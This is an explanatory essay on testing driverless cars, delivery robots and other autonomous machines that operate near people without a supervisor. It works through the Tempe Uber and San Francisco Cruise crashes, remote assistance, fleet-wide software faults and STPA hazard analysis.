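# Testing safety-critical autonomous systems that act near people without supervision

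## What it means for a machine to act near people without supervision

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its actions based on what it senses, instead of following a fixed sequence. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, care robots and some experimental ships. Engineers call such a machine safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill someone, and they test it before release to find those failures. For most of the history of dangerous machinery, a driver, pilot or operator also watched the machine at work and could correct failures that the tests had missed. Many autonomous systems now run among the public with no such person, and the people around them move, misread the machine and react to it. Testing therefore has to cover both the machine and what people do near it.

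On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit a child in Santa Monica, California. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation five days later. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The car carried no safety operator (an employee who rides along to take over if needed). The child had minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

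That event illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. It was an encounter, an episode in which a person and a machine can affect each other's movements. The child was a bystander, someone near the machine who neither uses it nor is trained to deal with it. An automated driving system was driving the car. Such a system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated limits, such as places, speeds and weather. These limits make up its operational design domain, which evidently included a school street at drop-off time. The car was in unsupervised operation, meaning that no person was watching continuously and ready to correct it in time.

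### Automatic and autonomous

*Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Helle, Schamai and Strobel, 2016) distinguishes between "automatic" and "autonomous", which people often use interchangeably. An automatic machine does exactly what its program prescribes, while an autonomous one makes choices. The paper also repeats an older remark that an autonomous system "has free will", but the distinction doesn't require that. For a tester, the important difference is whether the designer or the machine decided the response. The designer of an automatic door decided what it does when someone approaches, and the tester can check the door against that decision. The designer of a driverless car gave it goals and a way of choosing between actions, and the car works out what to do on the street.

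SAE International, the engineering society whose vocabulary most of the car industry uses, rejects the word "autonomous". Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives two reasons: the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on communication with outsiders, and even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. Those reasons are fair for a road-vehicle standard, but people still use the word because no other covers drones, lifting robots and ships.

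### Four kinds of supervision

"Unsupervised" needs equal care, since a company can employ plenty of people to look after its machines without any of them supervising one.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Can the person prevent a sudden collision? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous control | Steers and brakes the whole time, from inside or by remote link | Yes, within the limits of human reactions |
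| Watching, ready to intervene | Lets the machine act, watches without pause, corrects it | Often, if attention holds |
| Remote assistance | Gives information or advice when the machine asks | No |
| None | Nothing while the machine works | No |

SAE International uses the verb "supervise" only for arrangements in which a person watches the system as it operates. One of its examples is a car that parks itself while its owner stands outside holding down a button on the key. When a dog walks into the car's path, the owner releases the button and the car stops. The owner did not steer the car, but the dog's safety depended on the owner seeing it and letting go of the button.

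SAE's levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, describe how driving is divided between a human and the system. At Levels 1 and 2, a human drives with help and must supervise. From Level 3 upwards, the system does the entire driving task, including watching the road and responding to what happens there. Levels 3 and 4 differ in who handles the fallback, the response when something breaks or the car leaves its operational design domain. A Level 3 system may hand the fallback to a person, who must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system must handle it alone and bring the car to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, such as being parked at the roadside. The action that gets it there is a safe stop. A Level 5 system also handles its own fallback, but has no limits on where and when it can drive.

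Calling a vehicle Level 4 does not show whether anyone is supervising it on a particular trip. SAE International states that a level expresses the manufacturer's design intent, that no set of tests could conclusively verify it, and that the standard imposes no requirements. A Level 4 car on trial is still a Level 4 car when an employee supervises it from behind the wheel. Level 4 systems have existed for decades as driverless airport shuttles, which run on enclosed tracks with barriers that keep people out. Newer systems remove the barriers as well as the driver. Regulators are also allowing cars that a passenger cannot take over. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reported in July that US authorities had cleared the way for them.

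These levels apply only to road vehicles, but the question behind Level 4, whether the machine can reach a safer state by itself, applies to any unsupervised machine. A car can usually pull over, but a drone cannot simply stop in the air, and a robot holding a frail person upright makes things worse if it switches itself off.

### Why remote assistance is not supervision

In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee behind the levels, illustrates the boundary between Level 3 and Level 4. A driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle can pass only by crossing a double yellow line, so it signals a person in an operations centre. If that person steers the car round with a joystick, this is remote driving and the car counts as Level 3. If the person sends an instruction and the car carries out the manoeuvre,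 this is remote assistance and the car counts as Level 4.

Remote assistance begins when the machine signals for help, and its purpose is to let a trip continue. BSI (2023), from the British standards body, excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from its definition. AVSC (2023), a best-practice document from an industry safety consortium, likewise describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control, for a car designed to reach its minimal risk condition when circumstances exceed its capabilities.

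Waymo writes in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle, that they answer requests the car initiates, and that the car can reject their advice. About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43. Waymo gives the median one-way delay for its US centres as roughly 150 milliseconds. A question and its answer would therefore spend about 0.3 seconds in transmission, during which a car at 17 mph travels about 2.3 metres. The assistant would also need time to look at the scene and respond. In Santa Monica, no assistant could have helped, because the danger was over before the car could have sent a question.

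The boundary between remote assistance and continuous control is less clear at low speed. Waymo told the US Senate that some staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, though Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that this had happened only in training. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that Tesla's remote staff can take over and drive at up to 10 mph. A single car can therefore switch between remote assistance and continuous control within a trip.

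All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff step in. He argues that frequent help would undermine their claims to autonomy, but outsiders cannot check this without the numbers. Even frequent assistance would not amount to supervision, because an assistant who responds only when the car asks for help would not notice a child the car never asked about.

Remote assistance can also cause failures. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although every company assured the senator that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Tests that exclude the assistant cannot reveal this kind of failure.

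### The people near the machine, and what they know

SAE International sorts the people involved in driving automation into drivers, passengers, people on standby to take over, dispatchers and remote assistants, all of whom help run the vehicle or ride in it. It has no category for pedestrians. That is reasonable in a document about who drives, but a test plan based on the same list would omit the people most likely to get hurt.

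A user has chosen the machine and has usually been given instructions, but may not have read them. Co-workers in a factory or warehouse are trained and see the machine daily, so they know how it usually behaves and may come to rely on that. Emergency crews know their own job well but may be meeting this particular machine for the first time, during a fire or a crash. Waymo has a separate team to work with them. Remote assistants know the machine better than any of these groups but know the least about the street around it, because they see only what its cameras send.

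Bystanders can only guess what a machine will do by watching it. In August 2026, a two-year-old fell on a San Francisco crossing just as a Waymo car moved off from a stop sign. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* that the father rushed forward with the pushchair and put himself between the car and the child, and that the car stopped about 13 feet away. He said the car had signaled that it was yielding, but he did not wait to see whether it would. Waymo says the car had stopped before he moved. The published facts do not settle which account is right, but in both, the father stepped in front of the car because of what he believed it was about to do.

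Similar situations arise with other machines. In a factory, a fitter steps backwards out of a bay to inspect his work, into the path of a robot carrying parts. In a care home, a robot is helping a resident out of a chair when she changes her mind halfway and sits down again. The robot has to touch her to do its job, so it cannot follow a rule to keep clear of people. A drone lowers a parcel on a line into a garden and a child grabs it. At sea, the other person is often a trained officer on another ship's bridge, who expects certain manoeuvres. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, warn that an autonomous ship may confuse the people it meets if it responds differently from a human navigator to a vessel on a collision course.

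### What a test consists of

Vasanthan and colleagues at the Norwegian classification society DNV also set out the parts of a test, which are the system under test, a scenario, and a test oracle. The oracle is the person or program that decides whether the system passed.

In the Santa Monica case, the system might be the driving software alone, running in a simulator, or the complete car on a track. The scenario is a description of events with four adjustable values: where the SUV stands, when the child emerges, how fast the child runs, and how fast the car is going. Ten settings for each value give 10,000 tests, and each additional value with ten settings multiplies the total by ten.

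It is hard to define what counts as passing a test. The car failed under the rule "no contact" but, if Waymo's account is accurate, passed under the rule "brake as soon as the child is visible". NHTSA is asking whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school at that hour, which concerns its speed before any child was in view. A car could therefore brake perfectly and still fail on caution. Ships have long had the same problem, because the international collision rules use deliberately loose phrases, such as "safe speed", "ample time" and "good seamanship", that human navigators interpret. Vasanthan and colleagues report that turning these phrases into explicit criteria remains difficult. Even with a good rule for each test, a developer must still assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

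The two Waymo encounters also need different kinds of scenario. A dummy on a fixed track is a tolerable stand-in for a child who runs out from behind an SUV, because little that the car does will alter the child's path in the time available. The father's movements can't be fixed in advance, because he moved in response to the car. If it had stayed at the stop line, he might have picked up his daughter instead. Reproducing his behavior requires a closed-loop test, in which the machine and a real or simulated person react to each other.

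### The problem as Airbus engineers stated it in 2016

In an early description of the problem, Helle and colleagues wrote that autonomous systems are often safety-critical and that their makers intend them to interact with humans without explicit human supervision. They reviewed the testing methods then available and gave three reasons why testing these systems is difficult.

1. The environment is complex. The range of possible inputs is huge and partly unknown at design time, so nobody can test every case, as engineers traditionally tried to do with safety-critical systems.
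2. The software is complex. It assembles its own course of action towards a goal, adapts to its surroundings, diagnoses its own faults and reconfigures itself.
3. Behaviour is non-deterministic. A machine that learns may respond differently to the same input later on, so passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again.

The argument about learning does not apply to software that its developer freezes before release, because that software does not learn between tests. Updates bring the difficulty back, however. Vasanthan and colleagues note that the effect of a software change on overall behaviour is hard to predict, and that current rules for marine equipment do not explicitly require new software tests after such a change.

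Drawing on earlier work by Mili and colleagues, the Airbus engineers explain why the usual defences against faults fail. Developers can try to prove that a design is free of faults, but the proof cannot cover what the machine learns later. They can test and repair the machine, but this assumes that it will behave in the field as it did in the test. They can also build in fault detection and recovery, but this requires a description of correct behaviour in every working condition, which nobody has.

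Helle and colleagues rightly treat the absence of supervision separately from the three causes, as a "second angle" that makes testing more important. Removing the operator does not by itself add to the machine's code or surroundings, but it changes what happens after a fault that the tests missed, and the effect on expected harm can be quantified. Vasanthan and colleagues describe the same shift from the tester's perspective. As navigators hand over tasks to the system, testers "inherit" some of the responsibility that the bridge used to hold.

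Two of the paper's eight recommendations bear most directly on machines near people. The first is to test virtually, because a simulated car can fail without hurting anyone, many simulations can run in parallel, and work can start before the hardware exists. Google's cars had by then driven about 700,000 miles on real roads, but Helle and colleagues thought road testing was too slow and costly to become the general method. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, was driving over four million miles a week by February 2026, but few makers of care robots or ships could do the same. The second recommendation is to test continuously, using software that monitors whether the machine maintains its required properties in service, including in situations nobody foresaw.

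Neither recommendation comes with a method for testing interaction with people. The projects in the review concern satellites, aerial vehicles, mobile robots and a driverless-car competition, and the proposals deal with models, formal proof and automatic test generation. The omission is clearest in a warning that Helle and colleagues repeat about the limits of simulation. They list real-world complexity and noise, the realism of simulated sensor data, and the physics of the machine, but not the way people respond to the machine, such as a pedestrian reacting to an approaching car.

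## Why a missed failure costs more when nobody is supervising

A supervisor corrects some of the errors that remain after testing. Without one, all of those errors reach the public. Designers and testers must also foresee situations that an operator used to handle on the spot. Identical software repeats the same mistake in every machine of a fleet. People nearby also react to the machine in ways that tests with fixed human movements cannot show. Accidents in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023 support parts of this argument and complicate others.

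### The supervisor as a filter

Suppose a delivery robot makes one dangerous error in every 10,000 encounters with people, and a supervisor walking behind it catches 99% of these errors in time. If every uncaught error harms someone, harm occurs once in a million encounters. Without the supervisor, the robot makes as many errors as before, but none are caught, so harm occurs once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often.

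Write e for the machine's rate of dangerous errors and c for the share that the supervisor catches. Then:

harm with a supervisor = e × (1 − c)

harm without a supervisor = e

Dividing the second figure by the first gives 1 / (1 − c), which doesn't depend on e. The factor of 100 therefore applies however good the machine already is. To keep harm at the same level, the developer would have to cut the machine's own errors from one in 10,000 encounters to one in a million, and demonstrating that lower rate takes far more test encounters.

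A fleet of a thousand such robots, each with 100 encounters a day, would make ten dangerous errors a day. Someone would come to harm about once every ten days with supervisors, and ten times a day without them.

These numbers are invented, and the model wrongly treats every error as equally easy to catch. Supervisors are good at catching errors that develop slowly and look odd, such as a robot drifting towards a kerb, but bad at catching those that are over in half a second. Suppose a million encounters produce 100 errors, of which 90 are slow and ten are too fast for anyone to catch. If the supervisor catches 99% of the slow errors and none of the fast ones, 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 errors per million encounters cause harm. Without the supervisor, all 100 do, which is about nine times as many.

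All the additional harm in this example comes from the slow errors, which any onlooker could have seen coming. These errors hardly appear in the accident record of a supervised trial because the supervisors intervened before they caused accidents. A developer can find them only in the log of interventions.

### Tempe: a supervisor who was not watching

One objection is that no supervisor catches 99% of errors after hours of watching a machine that almost never makes any. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is good evidence for this. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo SUV with an experimental automated driving system, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The supervisor, an employee behind the wheel, had instructions to watch the road and keep her hands and foot hovering over the controls. Because the car had a supervisor, the crash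 doesn't show what happens when a company removes one.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's radar first detected the pedestrian from about 350 feet away, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

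| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path, or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Travelling along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
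| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plan to slow down gradually |

Each time the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to determine her direction. When it kept a label long enough to predict a path, it predicted that she would follow her lane as a vehicle or bicycle would. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still project such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

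Uber had also designed the braking to rely on the supervisor. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software did nothing for one second, so that it could check whether the hazard was real and the operator could take over. It didn't warn her that this second had begun. If the collision was by then unavoidable within the braking limit, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact speed. Uber designed it this way because it feared false alarms. Braking at the permitted limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 17, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up. The company had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other.

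The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin reacting, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

Her inattention was extreme, but the investigators regarded it as a typical effect of automation. They cited research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial plants in which people were "very poor" at monitoring automated systems, and even worse when the systems rarely failed. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. The catch rate c therefore tends to fall as the machine improves.

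If the supervisor catches 50% of failures, the robot in the earlier example harms someone once in 20,000 encounters, and removing the supervisor only doubles that rate.

| Share of errors caught | Harm per million encounters, supervised | Harm per million encounters, unsupervised | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 100 times |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 10 times |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 2 times |

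Fifty per cent is not an unreasonable figure for Tempe. An emergency that began at a random moment of that drive had about a one in three chance of beginning while the operator was looking down, and that does not account for slow reactions.

The objection refutes the factor of 100, but it doesn't justify testing less. If the supervisor catches only 50% of failures, the supervised robot already harms people 50 times as often as it would with a supervisor who caught 99%. Its developers overestimated how many failures the supervisor would catch, so their tests mattered more than they thought even before supervision was removed.

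Uber's earlier record had given little warning. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the other four, the operator supervising the car swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The software had no provision for people crossing between junctions, although Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally met them, and their training prepared them for it.

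### What the operator knew has to go into the machine

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises testers of American military systems, calls the human operator an "independent layer of safety mitigation". This independence is valuable because a person, though also fallible, usually doesn't make the same mistake as the software at the same moment. For example, the flaw that stopped Uber's software from recognising a woman with a bicycle did not affect the ability of the employee behind the wheel to see her.

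According to the guidebook, removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Operators spend years learning to avoid and contain the dangers of their equipment, and somebody must now build that experience into the machine. The tester's job is also logically difficult, because finding a hazard is enough to prove that it exists, but calling a system safe means claiming that no serious hazard remains. The guidebook excludes commercial systems, but this reasoning doesn't require the system to be a weapon.

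Much of what operators know is so obvious that nobody writes it down. Driving instructors don't need to tell pupils that if they run someone over, they should look under the car before moving it. For a driverless car, an engineer has to think of that situation and write the rule, and a tester has to think of it too and check the rule. Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, had written rules for what its cars should do after a collision, but one car's response to a collision on 2 October 2023 went badly wrong.

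### San Francisco: the car that moved again

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators after the crash, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to establish the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged their timelines. He advises readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the best light, since the company was trying to win back public trust. Parts of Exponent's analysis are also blacked out.

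At about 9:30 p.m., a Cruise taxi was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. The taxi was empty, and nobody was monitoring it continuously from a remote location. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman stepped onto it against the signal. During the 2.6 seconds she was in the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived.

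That prediction was correct, but oncoming traffic then stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking and threw her in front of the taxi. She landed about 21 feet ahead of it, and 0.78 seconds later the taxi struck her at 18.6 mph and its front wheel ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about how much the taxi was at fault for this first impact. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have narrowly avoided her if it had commanded braking the moment she landed, but it did so about half a second later. Drivers typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable human would probably have hit her too.

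Koopman looks further back, to almost five seconds before the impact, when the taxi's predictions put the woman and the Nissan on paths consistent with a collision. The software checked whether either path conflicted with the taxi's, but not whether the two might hit each other. Slowing down at that point would have left room for whatever followed. Koopman's standard is more useful for testing, because a tester wants to know what the machine could have done better, regardless of who was to blame.

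The next few seconds are less disputed. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged the woman, who was underneath it, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

In its analysis for Cruise, Exponent attributed the movement to a combination of two errors. The software chose its response partly based on where the impact occurred on the car. After a frontal collision with a person, the car was meant to make an emergency stop and stay put, but after a side collision it was meant to pull over to the outermost lane. The software located the impact using the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. By then the woman was so close to the front of the car that its laser scanners registered only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision.

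That mistake alone would not necessarily have made the car move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the car's map, so the software rejected the spot where the car had stopped, and the car drove on. Cruise said its own analysis agreed with these findings.

One of the side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but never identified them as a person's. The taxi stopped because her body was obstructing a wheel, and the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds registered as a fault in the car. Otherwise, Koopman notes, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

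Exponent, which largely excuses the taxi for the first impact, writes that an alert driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Koopman concludes that a supervisor on board could have prevented the dragging. This conclusion is counterfactual but fairly safe, because seven seconds passed between the taxi's setting off and its final stop, and anyone in the driver's seat would already have felt the collision. Even the operator in Tempe, who had been watching a video until a second before the crash, braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. A supervisor who is poor at anticipating collisions can still be very good at noticing them, so one who catches 50% of errors on average may catch nearly 100% of errors like this one.

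Cruise's remote assistants, in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. They could see and hear on slightly delayed video that the car had hit someone, but its software was already pulling it over without waiting for them.

### One fault in 950 cars

Cruise's cars all used the same collision software, so a fault in it could affect every car, whereas one human driver's misjudgment of a collision doesn't affect how other drivers judge theirs. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise recalled 950 copies of its driverless system and reported that 100% had the defect. From past driving data and simulations, it estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

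Somebody who drives 10,000 miles a year would take a thousand years to cover the shorter of those distances. Waymo's fleet, which was covering four million miles a week by February 2026, would take two and a half weeks, and about half a year for the longer one. The harm from a missed fault therefore depends on how often the fault produces an error, what share of those errors nobody catches, and how many encounters the whole fleet has before someone corrects the fault.

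Cruise's review took about three weeks. Its driverless cars kept running in California until the state suspended the company's permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused the rest of its driverless fleet two days later. Koopman criticises the company for not taking the cars off the road immediately after the crash. However, because the cars share software, one repair can fix them all. Cruise wrote an update that it said would have kept the taxi stationary.

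This fault had few chances to appear in ordinary driving. According to the *ODI Resume* (2025) that closed NHTSA's investigation, Cruise had identified 1,113 reports of a conflict between one of its cars and a pedestrian. Only five included a collision, three of which caused injury, so a fault in what the car does after hitting a pedestrian could have appeared in at most five of the reports. A tester who wants to find such a fault before the public does has to stage the collision, in simulation or with a dummy.

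Supervised fleets share software faults too. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that Uber's other Volvos were running the same system as the car in Tempe, so they all had the same weakness with people crossing between junctions. But each car had its own operator, and an operator distracted by a phone in one car did not affect the others. Without operators, a fleet loses the part of the system that varied from car to car.

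How far the Cruise case applies to other systems depends on how alike the machines in a fleet are. Household robots and delivery drones that receive the same update overnight resemble Cruise's taxis. A handful of autonomous ships, each with different equipment, would share fewer faults, although a single ship can do a lot of damage.

### Why the machine cannot simply stop

A machine that stops whenever it is unsure may still need a supervisor, because it can cause harm while stopping. The San Francisco taxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over to reach its "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, this condition is defined only as a stable, stationary state that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition does not guarantee that the risk is the lowest available or that reaching that state is harmless.

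Stopping when unsure also requires the software to detect its own uncertainty. Cruise's software recorded a side collision and acted on it, with no sign that it registered any uncertainty about whether the impact was to the side or the front. In Tempe, the changing labels in the log show that the software could not classify the object reliably, but it accepted each new label as correct without taking the earlier changes into account.

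Stopping carries risk even for a machine that measures its own uncertainty well. Uber held back its emergency braking because it feared that the car would brake hard for objects that were not there. In 25 of the 37 earlier incidents, another vehicle had hit a test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute these crashes to sudden braking, but a car that stops for no visible reason is more likely to be hit from behind.

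Cruise's taxis had become stranded in traffic and got in the way of emergency crews, and Koopman suspects the resulting criticism encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. He argues that after a collision the car should wait briefly for a remote assistant, and should not move until it has accounted for everyone nearby, including anyone who might be underneath. Staying still is sensible for a taxi, but if a robot arm has pressed somebody's hand against a bench, locking its joints keeps the hand trapped.

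Caution can also leave a machine unable to do its job. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot that moves only along paths it predicts to be safe finds none in a dense enough crowd. It stops or makes pointless detours, although a way through usually exists.

Some robots predict each person's movement separately. These predictions are good for the next half second but vague for five seconds ahead, so the robot has to treat a widening patch of floor around each person as possibly occupied. With only a few people around, there are gaps between the patches, but in a crowd the patches merge and cover every route.

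Better prediction narrows the area each pedestrian might occupy, but Trautman and Krause argued that a robot could still get stuck in a crowd. For example, a robot 60 centimetres wide might meet a row of people coming along a corridor with half a metre between neighbours. It could predict their paths perfectly and still find no way through if it assumed that nobody would change course. People get through such crowds because others make room for them. Trautman and Krause therefore built a planner that predicted the robot's path and the pedestrians' paths together, with each adjusting to the other. On recordings of people entering and leaving a building, its routes were about as good as those of the real pedestrians, or better.

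With their solution, a robot that counts on people to make room will get through the crowd, but it may run into someone who has not seen it or cannot move aside. The recordings could not show how often that would happen, because the people in them could not react to the robot.

### When people react to the machine

A robot freezes because its planner treats other people's paths as fixed, and many tests make the same assumption. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated what its emergency braking would have done if Uber had left it switched on. The NTSB reports that Volvo tried 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

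In every variation, the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. In the 17 successful runs, braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk clear of it. If she had noticed the headlights and stopped or stepped back, some of those runs might have ended in a collision. Volvo wanted to show how its braking would have responded, and fixed paths are adequate for that. But they cannot show whether she and the car would have avoided each other if she had reacted to it.

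Uber did something similar by feeding its revised software the sensor data recorded in the crash. According to the NTSB, the company reported that the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Once the software brakes, however, the recording no longer matches the event, because it shows a woman walking in front of a car that kept going.

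Let h be the person's path and m the machine's. In a test with a fixed path, the tester chooses h and the machine responds with m = f(h). If the person reacts to the machine, h also depends on m, so h = g(m), and the outcome must satisfy both equations. A tester can run f on thousands of chosen paths and never include the one that people would take in front of this particular machine.

Testing a robot's components separately cannot reveal a failure that occurs when every component works correctly. For example, two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step to the same side to let each other pass, and then both step to the other side. The same can happen when a robot meets a woman walking towards it. Its camera locates her correctly, its planner chooses the free side, and its motors carry out the plan. Each component would pass its own test, and the complete robot would get past a dummy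 on a rail smoothly. But because the woman is also trying to make way, the robot may block her several times, until she loses patience and squeezes past just as it starts to move.

The same equations show why recordings of human behaviour go out of date. A software update changes f, and people then adjust to the new machine. If pedestrians learn that a certain kind of car brakes early, some will step out sooner, and last year's recordings will not include that behaviour. The Department of Defense describes a related difficulty with soldiers who work alongside autonomous systems. A machine may behave differently from one scenario to the next, and people's responses vary with it, but current measures rely on isolated test cases that reveal little about how the two perform together.

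The father who stepped in front of a Waymo car in August 2026 is a better example of this part of the argument than the two accidents, neither of which proves it, because he moved in response to what he thought the car was about to do. The woman in Tempe looked towards the car about a second before it hit her, too late to do much, and investigators could not determine whether she had failed to see it, misjudged its speed or assumed it would brake. In San Francisco, the woman had no control over her movements once the Nissan had struck her.

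But with only a small change, the San Francisco crash would also have been an example. Koopman suggests that if the woman had seen the Nissan coming, she might have turned and run back to the pavement, across the path of a taxi that was accelerating because its software had predicted that she would be out of the way. A test with fixed paths would include that run only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

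## Choosing which human behaviours to test

Testers can stage a behaviour, such as a pedestrian turning and running back, only after someone has listed it as a scenario. Some scenarios come from past accidents, but a new kind of machine has had few. Engineers therefore also start with a harm they want to prevent and work out what the person and the machine would each have to do for it to happen.

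### Hazard analysis with people in it

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats people as parts of the system. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Nancy Leveson and John Thomas divide it into four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as a set of controllers, which may be software or people, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives.
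3. Find the commands that would cause a hazard in some context. These are called unsafe control actions.
4. Work out why a controller might give such a command.

Older methods mostly identify parts that can break. STPA also identifies accidents in which every part works, like the robot and the woman in the corridor who keep stepping to the same side. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a breast-screening robot, attributes such accidents to causes like mismatched timing and wrong assumptions between parts of a system.

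Leveson and Thomas assume that every controller acts on beliefs about the world. They call these beliefs a "process model" in software and a "mental model" in a person, but the analyst treats both the same way. A belief can be wrong because a sensor failed, feedback arrived late, or the designer never provided feedback. For each possible wrong belief, the tester can arrange an encounter in which that belief is false and observe what happens.

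### A delivery robot and a wheelchair user

On 12 September 2025, a Serve Robotics delivery robot got in the way of Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, who was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood. The Star's *A delivery robot collided with a disabled man on LA street* (2025) reports that the robot kept swerving into his path and then braked, and that he hit it as he accelerated to get round it. Serve explained that the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them had made the robot obstruct him. The robot then sensed a pedestrian close by and came to a full stop, which the company regards as its fail-safe state.

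A similar encounter, with invented measurements, shows how the four steps lead to a test. A pavement has 1.5 metres of free width between a wall and the kerb. A robot 60 centimetres wide meets a woman in a powered wheelchair 70 centimetres wide. They can pass with 20 centimetres to spare if they keep to opposite sides.

The obvious loss is an injury to the woman. Leveson and Thomas also count anything else that a person with a stake in the system finds unacceptable, and for her that includes being unable to get down the street. A hazard, in their definition, is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst surroundings. "The robot is on the pavement" does not qualify, because the robot has to be there to deliver anything. Two states that do qualify are:

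- The robot is in the wheelchair's path, closer than the wheelchair's stopping distance.
- The robot leaves less free width than the wheelchair needs.

The system diagram shows the software steering and braking the robot, and the woman steering and braking her wheelchair. Neither controls the other, and each has information about the other's actions only from observing them. Such diagrams don't usually include distances and shapes, so the analyst has to add the 20 centimetres separately.

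According to the handbook, a command can be unsafe in only four ways. The table applies them to one command by each party.

| How the command is unsafe | The robot's command to stop | The woman's decision to drive past |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | It keeps going after she has entered the narrow stretch | She waits, the robot waits too, and she is stuck |
| Given in the wrong context | It stops across her path as she speeds up | She heads for the gap that the robot is about to enter |
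| Too early or too late | It stops only once it is in the narrow stretch itself | She sets off before the robot has moved over |
| Too short or too long | It moves off while she is alongside, or stays in front of the only dropped kerb | She stops halfway through the gap |

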